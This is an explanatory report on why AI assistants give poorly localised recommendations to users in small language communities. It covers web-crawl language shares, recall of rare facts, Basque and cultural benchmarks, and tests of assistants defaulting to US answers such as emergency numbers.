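# AI assistants' recommendations for users in small language communities and local markets

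## Small language communities and how an assistant arrives at a recommendation

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are computer programs that answer questions in ordinary language. People use them to look up facts, draft letters and make small practical decisions, such as which bank to join, where to eat or how to register a car. Good advice on these decisions depends on the user's local market, meaning the firms, goods and services they can use where they live. For example, a supermarket that does not deliver to the user's street is no help. Users in small countries and small language communities often get answers that fit a larger market, usually the United States.

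If a resident of Tallinn asks an assistant in Estonian where to order groceries, a sensible answer would probably mention Selver, an Estonian supermarket chain. *The Language Blind Spot* (Żatuchin, 2026), a study of how assistants describe European brands, includes Selver among its local champions, which are firms that are leading or well known at home and little known abroad. Żatuchin also works for Rankfor.AI, which sells "AI visibility" services to brands, so the study has a commercial interest behind it. Whether the assistant mentions Selver depends on several steps, most of which took place long before the question.

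### Three kinds of community

A small language community consists of the speakers of a language with little text on the web. Some of these languages have a state of their own. *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) reports about 895,000 speakers of Estonian among Estonia's 1.4 million people. Icelandic has about 370,000 speakers. A state brings laws, a tax office, schools and newspapers, which all add text in the language. It also makes the language a good clue to a user's country, since someone who writes in Estonian most likely lives in Estonia. But many people in Tallinn speak Russian at home, and a question in Russian suggests that the user lives in Russia, a much larger country next door.

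Basque is a minority language spoken on both sides of the border between Spain and France. OBDILCI (2026), an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates that it has about one million speakers, or 36% of the people in the Basque Country. Only about 36% of web pages under the Basque domain, .eus, are in Basque, although 94% of the sites offer the language in some form. So much of the web's information about shops in Bilbao is in Spanish. An assistant also needs to know more than the user's country. It can correctly infer that the user is in Spain and still give the wrong income tax rules, because the Basque provinces set their own.

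New Zealand and Honduras are small countries that share a large language with many others. Their people have no shortage of text in English or Spanish, and assistants write both fluently. What the question lacks is any sign of where it comes from. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, give the example of someone asking for the emergency phone number: in English the right answer is 111 in New Zealand and 911 in the United States, and nothing in the wording settles which. French, they note, is an official language of 29 countries. They therefore separate fluency in a language from localisation, the adapting of an assistant to a country's language, laws, institutions and habits. A New Zealander can get perfect English and an American answer. (New Zealand has a small language community as well, the speakers of Māori, but most of its residents meet the problem in English.)

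### Pretraining: what the web contains

A language model, the part of an assistant that produces the text, begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, a computer runs through enormous amounts of text. At each point the model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next, and the computer then adjusts the numbers to make the actual next word more probable. After many repetitions the model can continue almost any text plausibly. It also picks up facts, because facts help with prediction. Its local knowledge is what it has learned about one place's firms, rules, customs and tastes. For example, the model knows of the Tallinn grocer Selver through a raised probability that "Selver" follows certain words, not through a stored list of grocers. A name that seldom occurred in the training text tends to be learned only weakly.

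Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has copied parts of the public web since 2008 and given the copies away. It releases a new crawl about once a month, typically with more than two billion pages. According to a Mozilla Foundation study that Common Crawl cites, at least 64% of 47 large language models published between 2019 and 2023 used filtered versions of this data. The crawler prioritises sites near the core of the web's network of links, which would tend to move a local shop's delivery page down the queue, since few sites abroad link to it. Common Crawl (2024) acknowledges that its data has "always been biased towards English content" and has asked speakers of other languages to suggest sites worth crawling.

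The table below shows each language's share of web pages and its number of speakers. For English, Basque, Icelandic and Tagalog, both figures come from *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of grammar and translation in 30 languages that uses a March 2026 crawl. The page shares for Estonian and Luxembourgish are from September 2025 and come from Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025). The number of Luxembourgish speakers comes from *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Philippy, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The last column divides the March 2026 share for English by each language's share, so it is approximate for Estonian and Luxembourgish, whose shares are older.

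| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of crawled pages | English pages for every page in the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,500 or more | 41.06% | 1 |
| Estonian | 0.9 | 0.117% | about 350 |
| Basque | 0.75 | 0.049% | about 840 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038% | about 1,080 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010% | about 4,100 |
| Luxembourgish | 0.4 | 0.004% | about 10,000 |

The English share has hardly changed since then. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports 40.58% for the July 2026 crawl. By comparison, English speakers make up 18.5% of the world's speakers, according to the count used in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026).

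Estonian has nearly five times as many web pages per speaker as English, counting everybody who speaks English as a second language, and Icelandic and Basque also have more per speaker than English. Tagalog, with 80 million speakers, has a smaller share of the web than any of the three, which Burkert and colleagues attribute to the dominance of English on the Philippine internet. Philippy and colleagues similarly observe that Yoruba, Igbo and Sindhi each have 50 to 100 times as many speakers as Luxembourgish but less text in the crawl. However, what a model learns about a local shop depends on the total amount of text rather than the amount per speaker, because the shop's name has to appear often enough in contexts that show what the shop does. Estonian's share of a two-billion-page crawl is a little over two million pages on all subjects, and only a small fraction of them can be about grocery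 delivery.

These shares are rough in other ways too. They count pages by main language, regardless of length. They also shift between crawls. Icelandic was ahead of Basque in September 2025 and behind it six months later. In *FineWeb2* (2025), a cleaned training collection made from Common Crawl data, Icelandic has 1.7 billion words and Basque 0.7 billion. The language labels on collections are not always reliable either. When Philippy and colleagues checked a sample from CCMatrix, a large set of translated sentence pairs, more than 99% of the sentences labelled Luxembourgish were in another language.

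More important for recommendations, a language's share of the pages is a fair guide to how much a model has read in that language but only an indirect guide to the model's local knowledge. Spanish has 4.66% of the pages, about 95 times the share of Basque, but that figure doesn't show how many of them are about Honduras. An English-language page about Tallinn adds to a model's knowledge of Tallinn without adding to the Estonian share.

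### Instruction tuning: from predicting text to answering

A model fresh from pretraining mostly just continues text. Given a question about groceries, it may produce three more questions, as if continuing an FAQ page. Instruction tuning turns the model into an assistant that follows requests by training it further on examples of requests with suitable responses. The model learns from these examples how long its answers should be, whether to use a list, and whether to ask which city the user means before answering. If most example questions about taxes or shops assume American circumstances, the model can also learn to assume them.

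Developers do not spread this work evenly across languages. Burkert and colleagues place ten large languages, including English, German and Korean, in a top group for which every major laboratory does dedicated training and evaluation after pretraining. Basque and Icelandic are in a middle group with strong institutions but without that investment. Their test does not include Estonian. Estonian has a smaller share of pages than Finnish, which is in the middle group, so it is unlikely to fare better.

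*EstLLM* (2026) describes the stages of a project to improve a language model's Estonian. The developers started with Llama 3.1, which Meta had already pretrained, and continued pretraining it, which means training it further on a large body of text. That text included the Estonian National Corpus of 2023, which holds web pages, Wikipedia, literature and academic writing. The developers also mixed in English text, code and mathematics so that the model would keep its existing abilities. They then trained it on requests and responses. Material like this greatly improves a model's Estonian, but it includes local details, such as which grocer delivers to Lasnamäe, a large housing district of Tallinn, only by chance.

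### Live search: what the assistant reads while it answers

Pretraining ends at some date, but shops keep opening, closing and changing their delivery areas. Many assistants therefore supplement what the model learned in training with live search, fetching web pages while they answer. The software first determines whether to search. If it does search, the model turns the user's question into one or more search queries (called query fan-out), a search engine returns results, and the software gives the model text from some of the pages along with the original question. The model then uses both to write its answer.

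Each of these choices can make the answer more or less relevant to Tallinn. A search for "toidukaupade kojuvedu Tallinnas", Estonian for home delivery of groceries in Tallinn, should bring up Estonian shops, while "best online grocery delivery" will mostly bring up articles for American or British readers. The user normally sees only the final answer. Żatuchin calls the combination of learned knowledge and fetched sources an "opaque mixture", and it is hard to tell from the answer whether a shop's name came from training or from a page the assistant had just opened.

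### Choosing the names and putting them in order

An assistant writes a list of recommended grocers the way it writes everything else, one word or part of a word at a time, based on the question, the fetched pages and the text it has already written. It does not normally score each grocer and sort the results, unless its developer has connected it to a database of shops. The names that come first are usually those the model gives a high probability at that point in the answer.

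A little bookkeeping helps to show what goes into that probability. Leave live search aside for a moment. The chance that Selver appears in the answer is then a sum over all the countries the user might be in:

P(Selver | question) = Σ P(country | question) × P(Selver | question, country)

This sum separates two possible causes of a bad answer, assuming the wrong country and naming the wrong shops for the right one, though no model carries it out as a separate calculation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model names Selver 90% of the time when it assumes the user is in Estonia and never otherwise, and that it assumes Estonia half the time. Selver then appears in 45% of answers. If the user adds "I live in Tallinn", the figure rises to 90%, although the model's information about shops hasn't changed. An assistant's default country is the one it assumes when the user names none. With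 live search, the fetched pages can change both the country the assistant assumes and the names it can offer.

Researchers often measure the outcome by recommendation share, the fraction of answers to a set of buying questions in which a given firm appears. If Selver appears in 60 of 100 answers, its share is 0.6. The measure is simple and easy to check, but it treats first place and fifth place alike, which matters if users try only the first shop on the list.

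The order of recommendations also depends on how much people have written about each firm. Popularity bias is the tendency to recommend frequently mentioned firms more than their fit for the user justifies. A frequently mentioned chain may well be the best choice for most people, in which case naming it first is not bias.

### Four ways the Tallinn answer can go wrong

The model may lack local knowledge because Selver and its competitors occurred too rarely in the training text. The assistant then invents a shop, names one that has closed, or gives only general advice about comparing delivery fees. The lasting remedy is to train on more and better text about Estonia, but live search can cover the gap in the meantime.

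In other cases, the model has learned about Estonian grocers such as Selver but answers for another country. It suggests Instacart, an American delivery service, in faultless Estonian. More training text about Selver would help little, because the model isn't using what it has already learned. Mor-Lan and colleagues make the same distinction between a model's ability to retrieve a fact and its tendency to select it. The remedy is to supply the country, whether the user types it, the app passes on the user's location, or the assistant asks.

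Live search can also lead to a poor answer. The assistant may have the right city but search in English, and so find a guide for foreign visitors or a ranking of European delivery apps. Such sources rarely mention a local shop that has little on its website or does most of its business through an app. To correct this, developers would have to change the language of the queries or the choice of sources, and shops would have to publish pages that a search can find.

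The last possibility is the hardest to identify because every fact in the answer may be correct. The model has learned about Selver, places the user in Tallinn and fetches Selver's own delivery page, but still puts an international platform first because far more has been written about it. Calling this a mistake requires a standard for what suits this user, such as price, range or delivery time. The remedy is to make the assistant weigh those things instead of the volume of mentions.

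An answer that lists a foreign name first is compatible with all four explanations, but a user can often narrow them down. The user can turn off live search and ask which supermarkets in Estonia deliver to the home. If the model cannot name any, it lacks the knowledge. If it names them only when the question mentions Estonia, the problem is the default country. With search back on, the cited pages show where the assistant looked. If they include Estonian sources and the local shops still come last, popularity is the likely cause. The faults also reinforce one another. An assistant that takes the user for an American will search for American shops, and the pages it fetches will then seem to confirm that it had the right country.

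## What assistants know about small places, their customs and tastes

Without live search, what an assistant can tell users about a small place depends on how often the relevant facts appeared in its training text and whether the model can recall them when needed.

### Rare facts

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measured how a model's accuracy on a fact varies with the number of training documents that mention it. The study took trivia questions such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?" and counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), answered about 25% of questions correctly when roughly ten documents mentioned the pair, and more than 55% when ten thousand did. For the rarest facts, the number of documents that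 mentioned only one of the two names did not predict accuracy. The models tested are now outdated, but the method is still useful for thinking about local knowledge. Whether an assistant knows that a shop delivers to a particular district probably also depends on how many documents mention the two together.

People who had the background text in front of them did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not harder in themselves. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Removing the documents made little difference for questions that had only a few, since the first model mostly got those wrong too. This is good evidence that repeating a fact in the training documents causes a model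 to learn it.

Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need around a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts, several thousand times as many as BLOOM has. They also doubted that more web text would help much, because the same facts tended to be common or rare in all the collections they compared.

The estimate now looks too pessimistic. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and distinguished between encoding a fact and knowing it, which an ordinary quiz does not do. In their terms, a model has encoded a fact if it can supply the answer after reading the Wikipedia text that leads up to it, and knows the fact if it can answer four differently worded questions without that text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them when they had to answer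 straight away. Rare facts were only a few percentage points behind popular ones in encoding, but often more than 25 points behind in recall. Letting the models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

When a recent assistant fails to name a local shop, the model may still have learned the name. Shopping questions probably make such names harder to recall. Calderon and colleagues found that models struggle with questions that reverse the order of the text they learned from. For example, a model may be able to say where the band Oasis played its first gig but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. When given several names to choose from, models picked the right one as readily in either direction. Text about Selver, the Tallinn grocer, usually starts with its name and goes on to what it offers, whereas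 a shopper starts with a need and wants a name. The study did not cover shops, but an assistant might well confirm that Selver delivers in Tallinn and still leave it out when asked which grocers deliver there.

The 95–98% figure doesn't apply to shops, though. Developers are likely to give Wikipedia priority in training, and the researchers kept only facts that do not change, which rules out opening hours and delivery areas. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) examines facts in documents that data filters would normally discard. Sources may give different accounts of these facts, and the paper tests whether a model can recover all the verified ones. Accounts of local customs often differ in this way. Two neighbouring valleys may cook the same dish differently, and a model that has learned one recipe may present it as the only one.

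### Basque trivia

*BERTAQA* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2024) compares models' local knowledge with their general knowledge, using 4,756 trivia questions with three possible answers each. About half concern the Basque Country and the rest are of wider interest. The local questions include where Julian Retegi, a champion of the Basque ball game pelota, was born, and the global ones include who wrote the James Bond soundtrack. The questions come from Basque-language sources, and professional translators translated them into English, so researchers can ask a model the same questions in both languages.

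The 2024 results are dated, but they give an idea of how large the problem was. In English, GPT-4 Turbo answered 72.2% of the local questions and 91.7% of the global ones correctly, and Claude 3 Opus scored almost the same. The average gap between local and global scores across all the models was 26.7 points. Random guessing would score 33.3%, so the local scores look better than they are. Assuming GPT-4 Turbo guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew about 58% of the local answers and 88% of the global ones.

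A small gap between local and global scores can mean that a model does poorly on both. Asked in Basque, Llama 2 7B, a small open model, scored 34.9% on local questions and 37.1% on global ones. The gap was only 2.2 points, but both scores were barely better than guessing.

In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) ran the Basque version on two models from late 2024. Their results appear in the table below those of Etxaniz and colleagues for two models from early 2024.

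| Model | Local questions, in Basque | Global questions, in Basque | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (early 2024) | 69.5% | 89.2% | 19.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus (early 2024) | 71.3% | 90.9% | 19.6 |
| GPT-4o (late 2024) | 74.8% | 91.0% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (late 2024) | 80.5% | 93.5% | 13.1 |

An open model that Sainz and colleagues had trained further on Basque text came between the two newer ones on local questions, at 77.7%.

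The gap in accuracy between local Basque questions and global ones narrowed during 2024, mostly because the models made fewer mistakes on both. The ratio between the two error rates barely changed: Claude 3 Opus got local questions wrong 3.1 times as often as global ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.0 times as often. For the two OpenAI models, the ratio stayed at 2.8.

Some of these facts are hard to find even with a web search. Etxaniz and colleagues took 50 local questions that the best models had got wrong and searched the web for the answers. They found about half easily and others only after several searches or a search in Basque, but they never found the rest. The questions are also a narrow sample of what a resident needs to know. They cover facts such as where a pelota champion was born, which don't help with practical decisions such as choosing a bank. The score is a better guide to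 how much a model has learned about the Basque Country than to how useful its advice would be there.

The weakness extends beyond Basque. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) presents 500 locally relevant questions for each of 31 languages, and none of the 11 models tested did well. Replacing the local questions with ones translated from English changed the best models' scores by more than 20 points in some cases, and it changed which languages appeared difficult. A high score on a translated test is therefore weak evidence that a model knows the places where people speak the language.

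### Local knowledge behind a weak command of the language

Most of the models that Etxaniz and colleagues tested did worse in Basque than in English, even on questions about the Basque Country. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, argue that such a comparison mixes up how well a model handles a language with how much local knowledge it can reach through that language. A model might find more of what it has learned about Nepal when asked in Nepali, and still score lower than in English because it misreads Nepali questions.

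To separate the two, they tested about 80 models in 13 languages on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The local set came mainly from regional tests, and native speakers confirmed that the questions depended on local culture. The general set needed no local knowledge. The models answered both sets in English and in the local language.

The two sets differ in difficulty, so percentages from one are not directly comparable with percentages from the other. The researchers therefore used the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It gives each question a difficulty *b* and gives each language model an ability *θ*, with a separate *θ* for each set of questions in each language:

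log-odds of a correct answer = θ − b

The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a chance of 80% means odds of 4, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The researchers assume that a question is equally difficult in both languages, so any difference between the languages appears in *θ*. They then define three gaps:

- GlobalGap = θ(general questions, local language) − θ(general questions, English)
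- LocalGap = θ(local questions, local language) − θ(local questions, English)
- KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

The GlobalGap measures the handicap of working in the local language when local knowledge makes no difference. The LocalGap combines the same handicap with any gain a model gets from answering questions about a place in that place's language. Subtracting one from the other should leave only the gain.

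Telugu and Nepali are in the lowest of the study's four groups by the amount of language data available. Their average GlobalGap was −1.22 and their average LocalGap was −0.27, so the KnowledgeGap was

−0.27 − (−1.22) = +0.95

If a model gets 80% of general questions right in English, a GlobalGap of −1.22 means it would get about 54% right in Telugu or Nepali. If it gets 80% of local questions right in English, a LocalGap of −0.27 means it would get about 75% right in those languages. The model still does better in English, but its accuracy falls far less on local questions than its weak command of the language would suggest.

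A likely explanation is that models learned much of their local knowledge from text in the local language. A Nepali question about a festival uses words that appeared near the answer in training, while an English translation may spell the festival's name in a way that rarely appeared there. This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that recall works best when a question resembles the original text.

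The KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of model-language pairs. It did not clearly depend on how much data a language had, whereas the handicap did. For Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and French, the average GlobalGap was only −0.54, small enough that models did better on local questions in the local language (a LocalGap of +0.22). The strongest models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also had small handicaps and usually did better on local questions in the local language. So a user who switches to English for a better answer about home may get a worse one, at least with a strong model.

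The true advantage may be smaller than measured. The general questions were originally in English and the local ones mostly in the local language. Anything lost in translation, such as an idiom or the usual form of a name, makes the general questions harder in the local language and the local questions harder in English. Both effects increase the KnowledgeGap. Native speakers removed poor English translations of the local questions, which reduces the problem but may not eliminate it.

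The Basque test allows a rough check because all its questions were originally written in Basque. Calculating the log-odds directly from the 2024 percentages and doing the same subtraction gives a KnowledgeGap of +0.16 for GPT-4 Turbo and +0.09 for Claude 3 Opus. Both figures favour Basque, but by much less than 0.95. Results from two models in one language can't settle the matter, though they are a reason for caution.

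Even a model that knows very little about Nepal could have a large positive KnowledgeGap, because the measure compares two languages. The study's languages also aren't small. Telugu and Nepali have many millions of speakers, and even Greek has more than ten million, far more than Estonian or Basque. Zhang and colleagues left out models that scored 35% or less on any set of questions, so their results are weak evidence about models that can barely read the language. Every question came with a list of answers, so the models never had to produce a local name themselves, which a recommendation requires.

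### Food, gifts and manners

Customs and tastes are harder to look up than facts such as a pelota champion's birthplace, because people follow them without writing them down and because they vary. In Estonia, for instance, a dinner guest who brings flowers brings an odd number, since even numbers are for funerals. An assistant that can name every Estonian president may still make the mistake of suggesting a dozen roses, which would be a good gift in the United States.

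Tests of everyday culture usually consist of questions written by local people. BLEnD, a large set covering 16 countries in 13 languages, includes questions such as what young people in Spain usually drink at a nightclub. CulturalBench covers subjects from food to greetings across 45 regions. People answered 92.4% of its questions correctly, while the models its developers tested scored between 28.7% and 61.5%. Another test uses role-play scenarios about *taarof*, the Persian rituals of politeness, and models were worse than people at recognising when the rituals apply. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, a critical review by Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), includes all three tests.

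The form of a question greatly affects how well models answer it. *MyCulture* (Hew, Low and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,326 questions about Malaysian food, dress, customs, arts, entertainment and religion, each in two versions. The ordinary version offers ready-made answers, while the open version requires a model to pick out all the true statements, put steps in order or match items from two lists. One question about food includes statements on what people serve with *nasi lemak*, a rice dish, and when they cook *rendang*, a slow-cooked meat dish. Most of the 14 models scored above 50% on the ordinary version and below 50% on the open one, and every model lost at least 17 points. Part of the loss is due to fewer lucky guesses, since the chance of guessing the right combination from four statements is under 7%, compared with 25% for an ordinary question with four answers. Even so, the lower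 scores are probably more realistic, because a user who asks what to serve at a Malaysian wedding gives the assistant no list to choose from.

Hew and colleagues also point out that most such tests treat a country as having one culture. Malaysia has Malay, Chinese, Indian and indigenous communities with different religions and food. Wine may be a good gift for one Malaysian host and a blunder with another, so an assistant needs to know more than the country to recommend a gift.

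Branco and colleagues object, more basically, that many tests measure the wrong thing. Some use questions about subjects such as famous paintings, novelists and Nobel laureates, which the web documents well, so a model can score highly even if it can't answer questions about how people live. Others use generalisations about what "people usually" do, and these become tourist clichés. Developers have also reused questions by translating them and changing the name of the country, which is how BLEnD came to include one about the main Thanksgiving dish in China. Many questions also name the country or a well-known local person, which people talking to an assistant at home seldom do. Branco and colleagues make this last criticism of the Basque test too, because a name like Julian Retegi already points to the Basque Country.

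Their own test has 327 questions that anyone who grew up and went to school in Portugal should be able to answer without being told the country. One is "What is the capital of stone soup?", a title that the town of Almeirim claims. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 35.8% correctly, and 77.7% when the researchers told it to assume a Portuguese context. The same instruction made almost no difference on a Portuguese version of BLEnD (55.2% without it and 54.7% with it), because those questions already named the country. Most of the model's errors on the first test without the instruction therefore came from not assuming a Portuguese context, rather than from not knowing the answer.

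The researchers asked their question writers to prefer questions that ChatGPT and similar assistants got wrong. This lowers scores, so Gemini's plain score of 35.8% is not an estimate of how often it goes wrong about Portuguese life. The researchers also required each question to have a single short factual answer, to keep out clichés and make marking automatic. That rule excludes most matters of taste. For example, a resident can usually tell a good present for a Portuguese host from a bad one, but no single present is correct. A test of taste would probably have to accept any answer that a fair number of residents give. Until researchers use such tests more widely, there will be less evidence on customs and tastes than on facts.

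### How scarce information becomes a low ranking

A recommendation also involves judging one thing better than another. Kerche, Zook and Graham studied such judgements in *The silicon gaze* (January 2026). Between March and May 2025 they sent 20.3 million questions to GPT-4o-mini, a small ChatGPT model that is now out of date. Each question, in English, asked which of two places has better bread, better music, smarter people and so on, through 311 comparisons. The places were 197 countries and territories, along with selected states, cities and neighbourhoods. The model had to answer with one name.

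The researchers asked about each pair of countries twice, once in each order. A country gained a point if the model chose it both times and lost a point if the model chose the other country both times. If the answer changed with the order, neither score changed. A country's score for bread could range from −196, if it lost to every other country, to +196.

Kerche and colleagues sort the patterns they found into five types of bias.

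| Bias | How it works | Example from the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | The model favours places with plenty of text that is easy to collect, most of it in English | France comes first for bread, while sub-Saharan Africa and the Arabian Peninsula do poorly |
| Pattern | The model repeats frequent pairings of words, whatever the evidence behind them | High-income countries come out as "smarter" and most African countries near the bottom |
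| Averaging | The model condenses many sources into one impression, which a single strong association can dominate | Iran comes first for poetry |
| Trope | The model repeats familiar stereotypes and slogans | Costa Rica, known for the phrase *pura vida*, has the best "vibes" |
| Proxy | Something countable stands in for a quality that is hard to measure | Countries with a lot of venture capital, such as Israel, rank high for "entrepreneurial spirit" |

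The types of bias overlap, and the researchers describe them as an interpretation. They did not test statistically which bias produced which ranking, and they could not see the model's training data. For example, the maps for bread and intelligence look alike, and either could reflect the amount of text, its wording or both.

Brunei and the Marshall Islands ranked lowest for bread and for "artsy" people. Both have very small populations, and little text has been written about them. Someone who had never heard anything about bread in the Marshall Islands could sensibly guess that it is about average, which would put the country near the middle of the ranking instead.

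Word probabilities help to explain this. A model that must choose between France and the Marshall Islands when asked about good bread will tend to name France, because "France" occurs near "bread" in a great many documents and "Marshall Islands" in very few. This happens even if nobody has written that Marshallese bread is bad. The Marshall Islands loses to Italy and almost every other country for the same reason. The scoring makes this worse because a narrow loss counts the same as a clear one, so a country with a slight disadvantage against every other country ends up at the very bottom.

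The low scores of little-known countries mean that the model consistently chose the other country. If it had been undecided, reversing the order would have produced many ties, and these countries would have scored near zero. Some of the choices may be reasonable, since a country with few people will also have fewer famous artists, but that reason is weaker for bread. Kerche and colleagues mention *kisra* and *bazin* among the African breads that may be largely missing from English-language and tourist writing.

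Places with little text can still rank high. Nigeria does well for musicians, which the researchers attribute to a few world-famous names such as Fela Kuti. Western Sahara comes last, although it has its own tradition of guitar music. Where there is little text, a place's rank can depend on whether one person or phrase from it happened to become famous abroad, so the rankings are a poor guide to small places even when they are flattering. Kerche and Graham (2026), in *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities*, describe a public website where people can look up how ChatGPT ranks their own country.

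Ordinary users rarely ask for a one-word choice between two countries, and forcing that choice removes the qualifications an assistant would normally add. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in its usual interface for the best country in the world, it gave a long answer with several criteria, but the countries it listed were still all rich and mostly Western. The study does not show how far the rankings would change in other languages. Zhang and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that a model would give more of the information it has about Estonian bread if the user asked in Estonian, but neither study tested this.

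## Which country an assistant assumes when the user names none

Someone who asks in Spanish for the national emergency phone number needs 112 in Spain and 911 in Mexico. An assistant may have learned both numbers and still give the wrong one, because it also has to select a country when the user names none. The country it tends to select is its default country, which can change with the language, the subject and the model. Some replies avoid the choice by listing several countries' numbers.

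If a model gives 911 when asked for the emergency number but 112 once the user mentions Spain, it has learned Spain's number but defaults to another country's. A test that names the country in every question can't reveal this wrong default.

### How often the American answer appears

In April 2026 Google Research published LocQA, a test that Mor-Lan and colleagues built to measure which country an assistant assumes by default. It has 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as when the fiscal year starts, what kind of plug households use and whether jaywalking can lead to a fine. Bilingual annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and looked up the answers for 49 locales, which gave 2,156 answers. A locale is a country paired with one of its languages, so Switzerland counts once for French and once for German. The translators had to keep the country out of the wording.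 In Hebrew, for example, they used a general word for parliament because the usual term, Knesset, refers specifically to Israel's parliament.

The researchers sent the questions to 32 models with no instructions and no information about the user. Gemini 2.5 Flash then recorded which of the known answers each reply offered as correct. Human checkers reviewed a sample of 80 of these judgments and agreed with 92% of them.

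Simply counting American answers would exaggerate the bias, since some of them are also right elsewhere. The legal drinking age is 21 in Indonesia as well as in the United States, so a model that answers "21" in Indonesian has made no mistake. The measure therefore subtracts the overlap:

US bias = observed share − expected share

A model's US bias is its observed share of US answers minus the expected share. The observed share is the fraction of its replies that include the US answer. The expected share is the fraction of question-country pairs for which the US answer is also the correct local one. Suppose a test asks 10 questions in a language spoken in two countries, which makes 20 pairs. If the US answer is correct in 3 of the 20 pairs, the expected share is 0.15. If a model gives the US answer in 5 of its 10 replies, the observed share is 0.50, and its US bias is 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35.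 A model that gave US answers only as often as expected would score zero.

Mor-Lan and colleagues calculated the bias for each of the 11 languages other than English and averaged the results, so that Spanish, with its 20 countries, would not dominate. Across the 32 models, the US answer appeared in 50% of replies, compared with an expected 26%, for an average bias of 0.24. Individual models ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

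A reply counts towards the observed share if it includes the US answer as a valid option, even in a long list. A model can also get a low score by avoiding concrete answers. About 18% of replies contained neither a correct local answer nor the American one, although excluding them produced a similar ranking of models. The measure counts no foreign answers except American ones, so a model's score would not change if it also offered British answers to Korean users. LocQA therefore shows that American answers appear too often, but not how much more often they appear than answers from other large countries.

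The questions people actually ask depend on the country less often. For *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) collected about 3,000 questions that people had put to chatbots in English, on subjects such as health, money and law. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered them. Another model then checked the answers for American laws, institutions or amounts presented as if they applied everywhere. For example, an answer might tell a saver that insurance covers deposits up to $250,000, although the limit at an Estonian bank is €100,000. About 9% of answers failed this check without live search and 13% with it.

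Many of the questions, such as which foods are high in protein, have the same answer everywhere, so the failure rate among questions that depend on the country must be higher than 9%. The figure is also unreliable, because people evidently find it hard to judge when an answer is too American. When two of the researchers marked a sample by hand, their agreement on this criterion was only 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it rose to just 0.40 after they discussed their differences.

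### Adding the American answer or replacing the local one

LocQA's average doesn't show how much the American answer matters to the user, which varies widely. Mor-Lan and colleagues sorted the replies by what happened to the local answer.

| What the reply does | Share of replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the US answer to a correct local one | 17.5% | Asked in Korean for "my" international phone code, a model lists +82 for Korea, +1 for the US and Canada, and +81 for Japan |
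| Prefers the US-aligned answer where a language has several valid ones | 8.7% | Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, a model gives only 911 |
| Replaces the local answer with the US one | 6.5% | Asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, a model gives 17 September 1787, the date of the US constitution |
| Explains the local answer by comparison with the US | 1.4% | Asked in Spanish how many forms verbs have, a model answers for Spanish and adds English as a comparison |

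Most of the other replies that contained the US answer were correct locally too, as with the Indonesian drinking age.

Adding an answer for another country usually does little harm if the reply labels the country. A Korean user will recognise +82 as Korea's calling code and ignore the other numbers. The extra answer still takes some attention and may reduce the user's trust. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of errors in chatbots' answers, felt uncomfortable when a chatbot assumed they were in a place such as the United States, as if the answer wasn't meant for them. An addition can do more harm in a short list of recommendations, where an American shop may replace one the user could have visited.

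When the American answer replaces the local one, the user has no correct answer to choose. Some replacements are easy to notice, such as the date of the wrong country's constitution, but a wrong tax deadline is hard to tell from the correct one. Assistants add the American answer alongside the local one about 2.7 times as often as they replace the local one, so replacements do more harm in total if each is at least three times as harmful as an addition. That seems likely for questions about taxes and medicines, and less likely for LocQA's question about the first letter of the alphabet.

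Emergency numbers are the clearest case of an assistant assuming the wrong country. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* describes a test in which 29 chatbots, most of them intended for mental health support, received messages from an imagined user at growing risk of suicide. Most of the chatbots gave American emergency numbers. Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) adds that 18 of the 23 chatbots that suggested emergency care initially gave numbers for another country. Even after the researchers stated the location, only just over half of the apps gave the right number, so a wrong default was not the only fault. The study dates from 2025 and included only five general-purpose models, so it is a poor guide to how often the leading assistants make this mistake now, but it shows that the mistake can leave a person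 at risk of suicide without the right number to call.

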